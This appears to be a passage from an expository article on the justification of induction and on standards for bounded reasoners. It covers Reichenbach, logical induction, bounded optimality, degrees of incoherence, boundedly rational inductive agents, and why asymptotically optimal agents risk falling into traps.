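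Critics have mainly objected that the advice depends on which possibilities we allow. With some other lists of possible colour patterns, the same analysis of the emerald problem recommends predicting grue. Colin Howson and others concluded that Kelly's approach does not answer Hume, who wanted grounds for a particular inference. Daniel Steel thinks it solves a significant part of the problem of induction. The advice also depends on which changes of answer we count. If we count only changes from a true answer to a false one, a method may predict a switch to blue again and again without penalty, as long as it doesn't give up "all green" after adopting it.

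Kelly's preference also does not help with Reichenbach's original problem. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and we want to know which. If a method is sure to get this right eventually, we can show it white swans until it answers "white", then black ones until it answers "black", and repeat this as often as we like. No such method has a maximum number of changes, so they all tie. The same problem arises for limiting frequencies, because any finite run of tosses is compatible with any limit. Learning theorists have since extended their approach to random samples, but Reichenbach could not assume random sampling without presupposing what he wanted to justify.

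Kelly, in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, acknowledged that Reichenbach's defence had almost no philosophical following left, but he credited it with inspiring learning theory.

### Whether such a norm gives advice

Salmon and Laurence BonJour objected that Reichenbach allows us to say anything in the short run, which is when we use induction and need a justification for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports this objection and also describes the dispute over Kelly's approach. The objection implies that a norm that any finite behaviour satisfies gives no advice. John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead makes the same point.

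Huber's *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* compares convergence to logical consistency. Beliefs can be consistent without being good, but inconsistent beliefs are clearly bad. Similarly, estimates that converge may still be worthless, but estimates that never converge are worse. The norm rules out a sceptic who never draws a general conclusion, however many black ravens he sees, because if all ravens are black, he never concludes that they are. It also rules out a method that always expects the next emerald to be blue. Hilary Putnam, another student of Reichenbach's, used convergence to argue against a serious proposal, Rudolf Carnap's formulas for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

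Huber's reply succeeds if the norm applies to methods. Someone about to commit to a rule that will never converge can discover this by inspecting the rule. But the norm doesn't help someone who has 100 tosses and needs an estimate. Even for methods, the norm is very easy to satisfy. A rule that always estimates 1/2 can be amended to switch to the straight rule after 10<sup>100</sup> tosses. The amended rule converges, although nobody will ever see it give a different estimate from the original.

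### What the criterion adds

The logical induction criterion is open to the same objection. A logical inductor's prices on the first N days can be anything, just as a convergent rule's first N estimates can be. Neither standard gives a rate of convergence, and neither does the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on the merging of opinions. Anyone who rejects Reichenbach's defence because it doesn't constrain short-run estimates has the same reason to reject the criterion as a guide to what to believe today.

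But the criterion is stricter than Reichenbach's condition in the limit, and it excludes the rule that made that condition look absurd. Suppose a reasoner prices both "toss n lands heads" and "toss n does not land heads" on day n at the observed frequency plus 1000/n, capped at a dollar. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, then from about day 2,500 the two shares together cost 1 + 2000/n dollars and are worth exactly one dollar. A trader who sells one pair a day makes about 4,600 dollars between day 2,500 and day 25,000, and as much again each time the number of days grows tenfold. The trader takes no risk and the profit has no ceiling, so the reasoner fails the criterion. Reichenbach's condition allows the rule because each day's error shrinks to zero, but the trader's profit is the sum of the errors. The criterion therefore enforces something like Salmon's first condition in the limit.

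The criterion also covers every pattern that an efficient trader can recognise, while the straight rule tracks a single frequency. If a coin always alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, the straight rule converges to 1/2, which counts as complete success by Reichenbach's definition. A reasoner who kept pricing each day's toss at 50 cents would lose 50 cents a day to a trader who bought heads on odd days and sold heads on even days, so a logical inductor has to learn the alternation. Schurz gives the example of rain in London. Counting rainy days is enough to estimate how often it rains in the long run, but forecasting tomorrow's rain requires looking at days that had similar weather beforehand. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of similar cases for which there are enough data. Under the criterion, the reasoner does not have to choose one class, because traders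 can bet on any class they can identify efficiently.

The closest idea in the philosophical literature also began with Reichenbach. When asked why we should prefer induction to a clairvoyant who predicts better, he answered that we would need induction to check the clairvoyant's record. Schurz developed this into "meta-induction", a method that averages the predictions of other methods and gives more weight to those that have done better. In the long run it does as well as the best of them, and unlike the criterion it has worst-case limits on its short-run performance. Schurz's original theorems cover finitely many methods, whereas the 2016 algorithm must handle an infinite list of traders.

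The largest difference is that the criterion requires the reasoner to be right about theorems before their proofs arrive. Convergence in Reichenbach's sense requires only that each sentence's price eventually settle on the right value, so a reasoner that prices every sentence at zero until it sees a proof meets that standard. Kelly's preference for few reversals would even favour this reasoner, since it changes its mind at most once about any sentence. But this reasoner fails the criterion, because under provability induction the day-n price of the n-th theorem on an efficiently computable list must approach a dollar as n grows, however long the proofs take.

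## Other standards for limited reasoners

A standard for limited reasoners can constrain how they perform on particular days. Schurz's meta-induction, for example, has bounds on its errors after any number of predictions. Bounded optimality requires the best program that a given machine can run, and degrees of incoherence measure how much a bookmaker could win from the reasoner's current prices. The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents instead keeps an asymptotic standard, and applies it to choices rather than beliefs.

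| Standard | What it requires on a given day | What someone must supply in advance | A bad reasoner that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Nothing | A deductive process and a class of traders | One with nonsense prices for 10<sup>100</sup> days |
| Bounded optimality | Whatever the best program for the machine would do | The machine, the likely environments and a way of scoring | One that fails outside the listed environments |
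| A low degree of incoherence | Prices that offer a bookmaker little sure profit | The set of possible worlds | One with consistent prices that never learns |
| Boundedly rational inductive agent | Nothing | A class of hypotheses | One that repeats a known mistake for ever, but more and more rarely |

### The best program for the machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian wanted a definition of rationality that a real computer could meet. They objected to judging a program by the answer it eventually reaches, because a chess program might always find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Much the same objection applies to the 2016 algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues.

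Their alternative starts from a machine M, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a score for everything that happens. Write V(l, M, **E**) for the average score that program l earns when M runs it. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher average:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that M can run. The environment carries on while the program computes, so slow thinking lowers the score. A chess program that runs out of time loses the game, however good its next move would have been.

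Some program always meets this standard if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold any one of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify such a program.

They do find the best programs for a much simpler job, sorting mail. A machine scans an address and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can run several recognition procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the average reward from following the procedure's advice. Suppose there are three, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in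 time, so with 6 seconds available it runs the 5-second one.

If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the machine can run procedures one after another and act on the best advice it has when the letter arrives.

| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
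| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

In the fourth row, the machine has only the 2-second advice if the letter arrives between seconds 2 and 7, and the 5-second advice if it arrives later. No other program scores above 0.25. Russell and Subramanian give efficient methods for finding the best sequence of many procedures. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different sizes, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when letters came at six a minute, without extra hardware.

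This standard applies from the first letter. A sorter that threw away its first million letters would score worse than one that sorted them, so it would not be bounded-optimal. But the designer has to know the running times, the qualities and how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian prove that a designer can learn the qualities from sample letters and end up with a program close to the best one, as long as future letters come from the same source as the sample. They concede that this assumption is too restrictive, since an agent that learns may change what it encounters later.

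Because the environments must be specified, a bounded-optimal program can answer a mathematical question without doing any arithmetic. If the only task is to say whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, the program just prints the right answer, much like Eisenstat's trader with the digits written into its program. Whoever chose this program had to know the digit, though the program itself isn't omniscient. With a wide enough range of tasks, the answers won't fit in memory and the best program needs a method for computing them, but finding that program still requires knowing how well each candidate would do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe this as moving the decision problem from the agent to its designer. They add that bounded-optimal agents are hard to design in general.

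Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult for larger sets of programs and also offered a looser version. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, in every class of environments more complex than n₀, its worst result on a machine k times faster is at least as good as any rival program's worst result on the original machine. They compare this to the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when describing a sorting algorithm's speed.

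One construction handles any deadline by running the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. With the three mail procedures on a machine four times faster, it produces advice of quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the 2-second procedure followed by the 5-second one reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the construction is never behind.

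This is a limit standard too, because nothing bounds n₀. But the same k and n₀ must work against every rival program, so the guarantee is uniform. Eisenstat showed that no computable reasoner can have a uniform guarantee against all efficient traders. One is possible here because the rivals all run on one machine, whereas an efficient trader's running time may grow as any power of n. The factor k is also a definite number, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

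### What a bookmaker can win per share

A degree of incoherence can be calculated from the reasoner's prices and a list of possible worlds, without the description of the environments that bounded optimality needs. De Finetti divided sets of prices into coherent and incoherent ones. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) thought some incoherent prices were worse than others, and in *Measures of incoherence* they tried to measure how much worse.

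The size of the bookmaker's sure profit is not enough, because doubling every bet doubles the profit without making the reasoner any more confused. They therefore divide the sure profit by the size of the bets. Suppose the bookmaker buys $\alpha_i$ shares of sentence i at price $p_i$, with a negative number for a sale, and let $V_i$ be 1 in worlds where the sentence is true and 0 elsewhere. In its simplest form, the degree of incoherence is

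$$\max_{\alpha}\ \frac{\min_{\text{worlds}}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,(V_i-p_i)}{\sum_i|\alpha_i|},$$

or zero if the bookmaker has no sure profit.

A bookmaker can exploit the reasoner who prices A and "not A" at a third of a dollar each. Buying a shares of A and b shares of "not A" costs (a + b)/3 dollars and pays at least the smaller of a and b. Two shares of one sentence and one of the other cost a dollar and may pay only a dollar, so they guarantee no profit. The bookmaker does best by buying equal numbers. One share of each gives a sure profit of 1/3 of a dollar on two shares, so the degree of incoherence is 1/6. Dragonevskiy's test of language models gives the same figure because it also limits the total number of shares.

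There are other ways to measure the size of the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, used the amount that one side or the other would have to put up to cover its possible losses. If there are several bets, we can add up their sizes or take only the largest. For the same two prices, this gives six answers:

| Size of a bet | Add up the bets | Take the largest bet |
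|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| What the bookmaker could lose | 1/2 | 1 |
| What the reasoner could lose | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The figure of 1/2 in the second row is the bookmaker's return on the 67 cents it pays out. Schervish and colleagues see advantages in each method but find that counting shares behaves best mathematically. Suppose a reasoner buys a share that is certain to be worthless. If we divide by what the reasoner could lose, the result is 1 whether the share cost a cent or 99 cents, and it drops to 0 if the share was free. If we count shares, the result is 0.01 for the one-cent share and 0.99 for the 99-cent share.

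The measure applies from the first day and reflects partial improvement. A reasoner that moves its prices from a third of a dollar each to 45 cents each reduces its degree of incoherence from 1/6 to 1/20, even though a bookmaker can still make a sure profit. People whose beliefs are never perfectly consistent can use such a measure to tell whether they are improving.

Schervish and colleagues also apply it to ordinary statistics. Many statisticians reject a hypothesis whenever data at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time if the hypothesis were true, however noisy the data are. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, we have one noisy measurement of it, and both mistakes are equally bad. The 5% test is then the best choice for someone who gives "the quantity is 0" a probability of 76% if the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and 67% if the standard deviation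 is 2. A statistician who uses the 5% test in both cases is in effect offering two prices for a bet on the same claim, which lets a bookmaker make a sure profit of about 8 cents for every dollar the statistician stands to lose.

It is hard to decide which worlds count as possible for a reasoner who cannot see every consequence of its beliefs. If we use only the worlds that arithmetic allows, the measure becomes unfair. Someone who prices "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" at 50 cents has a degree of incoherence of 1/2, three times that of the reasoner with the two thirds. The measure also ranks reasoners badly when they price the ten sentences that give the possible values of a remote digit nobody has computed. A reasoner who prices each sentence at 10 cents has a degree of 0.9, because the bookmaker can buy the true one for 10 cents. Pricing each at 50 cents gives only 0.5, although those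 prices add up to five dollars instead of one.

We could instead use every world that respects "and", "or" and "not", as the criterion does. Then all of these prices have a degree of zero, but so does a price of 99 cents for "the digit is a 9". *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes such rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They present this as an answer to Savage's challenge, which they describe as how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn merely by thinking. Any proposal of this kind has to specify what the bookmaker is allowed to know, which Hacking and Eells disagreed about.

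The measure also leaves out learning, because it uses only one day's prices at a time. Suppose a reasoner prices an undecided sentence at 20 cents on odd days and 80 cents on even days, and prices its negation at 80 and 20. The prices are consistent every day, so the degree of incoherence is always zero. A trader who buys the sentence on odd days and sells it on even days makes 60 cents every two days with no more than 20 cents at risk, so the reasoner fails the criterion. The fair-coin reasoner who still gives even odds after a million heads also has a degree of incoherence of zero.

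The 2016 algorithm meets the criterion, but its degree of incoherence is 1 every day, the worst possible, because a bookmaker can always buy a bet on some very long sentence of the form "B or not B" at a price of zero. To get a more informative figure, we would have to restrict the measure to a fixed list of sentences we care about.

Even then, the total number of mistakes may not affect the result. If we divide the guaranteed loss by the sum of the bets, a reasoner who prices one pair of sentences at a third each has a degree of 1/6, and so does one who makes the same mistake about a million unrelated pairs. If we divide by the largest bet instead, the second reasoner's degree is about 333,000. Neither figure depends on whether the mistakes concern anything important.

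### Hypotheses that keep their promises

A reasoner can have sensible beliefs and still choose badly, so Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer apply their standard to choices. In each round, an agent picks one of finitely many options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. A *hypothesis* is a rival program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The theory assumes some class of hypotheses, such as all those that run within a given time limit.

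An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate on average. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round t and $r_t$ is its reward, then for every margin ε above zero,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all large enough }T.$$

The second condition, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more reward than the agent estimates. The agent may reject such a hypothesis in infinitely many rounds only if it has good evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis's advice in some rounds, the *test set*, and adds up the reward received minus the reward promised over those rounds. At the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this running total must go to minus infinity.

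Oesterheld and colleagues use a bet on pi to show how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment of x<sub>t</sub> dollars and a payment in dollars equal to the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The digits look random, so a sensible agent should bet on pi when the sure payment is below 50 cents and take the sure payment when it is above.

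1. Suppose the agent only has to avoid overestimating. It could always bet on pi and alternate its estimates between 0 and 1, since these average 50 cents. This condition puts no limit on its choices.
2. Add the hypothesis "take the sure payment", which promises exactly x<sub>t</sub>. It always keeps its promise, so its total is always zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least x<sub>t</sub>.
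3. Add the hypothesis "bet on pi", which promises 49 cents. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the rounds in which it tests this hypothesis pay 50 cents on average, so the total grows by about a cent per test. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often too, and its estimate is eventually at least 49 cents. The same holds for 49.9 cents and for any other promise below 50.
4. The agent's estimates are now at least as high as the better of 50 cents and x<sub>t</sub>, up to an error that vanishes. Since it does not overestimate, its average reward must be that high too. It can only achieve this by choosing sensibly in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

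If the sure payment alternates between 30 and 60 cents, always taking it earns 45 cents a round and always betting on pi earns 50. An agent that meets both conditions earns 55 cents a round in the long run.

The general theorem is that if some easily identified option guarantees at least L<sub>t</sub> in each round, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L<sub>t</sub>. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. Suppose that in each round the agent can either keep 50 cents or accept bets that leave it with 17 cents whatever happens. Its long-run average reward will be at least 50 cents, so it avoids this Dutch book in the limit.

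But this protection applies only to the average. The simple hypothesis "accept the bets" promises a dollar every time. The agent can never earn more than 50 cents a round, so its estimate is below the promised dollar in infinitely many rounds. To keep rejecting the hypothesis, the agent must test it infinitely often, losing 33 cents each time, so its total loss grows without limit. If the tests come in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the agent has lost 330 dollars after a million rounds, or about 0.03 cents a round. The coverage condition requires the agent to keep taking these losses, whereas a reasoner that let an efficient trader make this riskless profit would fail the criterion.

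Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has a money balance and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps overestimating rewards runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance so that it can eventually afford another test. For example, hypothesis i can receive 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n.

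The proof shows that the total overestimate in the first condition never exceeds the total allowance paid out, which with this formula is about 12.3 dollars after 1,000 rounds, or 1.2 cents a round. There is no comparable bound on how long a good hypothesis may have to wait. A hypothesis that promises 50 cents and has not yet won an auction can bid that much only after its allowance has added up to 50 cents, which takes about 150,000 rounds for the fifth hypothesis on the list and about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the tenth. The order of the list matters as much here as in the 2016 algorithm, and the theory gives no guidance on how to choose it.

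The auction has a practical advantage over logical induction because it needs no brute-force search for prices. The agent also needs only slightly more computing than any of its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. It needs this extra computing because otherwise a hypothesis could run a copy of the agent and always recommend a different option, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

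The theory doesn't require consistent probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They say that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit, and they regard this as a necessary tradeoff for a standard that a designer can meet without knowing the environment.

### When a test can be fatal

Testing forever costs little if each test costs at most a dollar and doesn't affect the next round. The agent in the theory aims only for the best reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later ones. But if one option pays 50 cents a round and the other is a trap that pays nothing and makes every later reward zero, testing the trap even once loses 50 cents in every round that follows.

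The hypothesis "take the trap" promises a dollar. If the agent never takes the trap, it earns 50 cents a round, so its estimate is below a dollar infinitely often and the hypothesis keeps promising more. The agent has never tested the hypothesis and so has no evidence against it, which violates coverage. Every boundedly rational inductive agent that covers this hypothesis therefore eventually takes the trap, even though nothing supports the promise. Afterwards it can still meet the standard by estimating rewards of about zero and receiving them.

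*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for agents that plan ahead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its *value* at any point is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1.

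The best possible value is calculated from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no agent could do better from inside it. The standard is therefore very lenient, much as the criterion allows any finite period of bad prices. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is nevertheless too dangerous to meet. They assume that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, and argue as follows.

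1. Suppose some situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries a certain action in it seven times and then never again.
2. Imagine an environment that matches the real one exactly, except that the eighth try brings the maximum reward for ever after. A computer could simulate this environment, and since the agent never makes the eighth try, it has the same experiences in both.
3. In the imaginary environment, the agent keeps passing up the maximum reward, so its value does not approach the best possible one. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
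4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such action infinitely often. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 tries with a probability of at most 37%, and 1,000 tries with a probability of at most 0.004%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated", they mean that opportunities for its own destruction stop recurring, which in the real world would mean losing most of its abilities. A weaker version of asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the agent's average performance, leads to nearly the same result.

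Asymptotic optimality would have required one of the paper's authors, as a child, to jump from a great height to find out whether he could fly. He thought it unlikely that he could, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

An agent that weighs the risks can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always pays 50 cents. The other either never pays, or pays nothing until some unknown step and a dollar from then on. The agent initially gives "never" a probability of one half, and it discounts each later step by 10%. Trying the second button at the start and giving up if it fails has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying. But if the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" is about 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent that is best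 by its own probabilities then gives up on the second button for good. It may be wrong, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues call its behaviour reasonable.

Logical inductors avoid this problem as long as they only form beliefs. The deductive process produces the same theorems whatever the market prices are, so a bad price on one day does not prevent the reasoner from learning the next. The traders that test the prices are hypothetical, as are their losses. Errors become dangerous when someone acts on the prices. A logical inductor could wrongly price "this mushroom is safe to eat" at 99 cents on the only day anyone relies on that price, and still meet the criterion.

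Bounded optimality handles traps better, because a program that falls into one loses score. But the designer has to know about the traps beforehand to include them in the list of environments with reasonable probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest getting this knowledge from a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It explores by letting the mentor choose the action, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

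This guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it puts no bound on how long Mentee takes to catch up. But it makes the wait safer if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters. Cohen and colleagues also describe a result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, and the agent copies only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy is finite.
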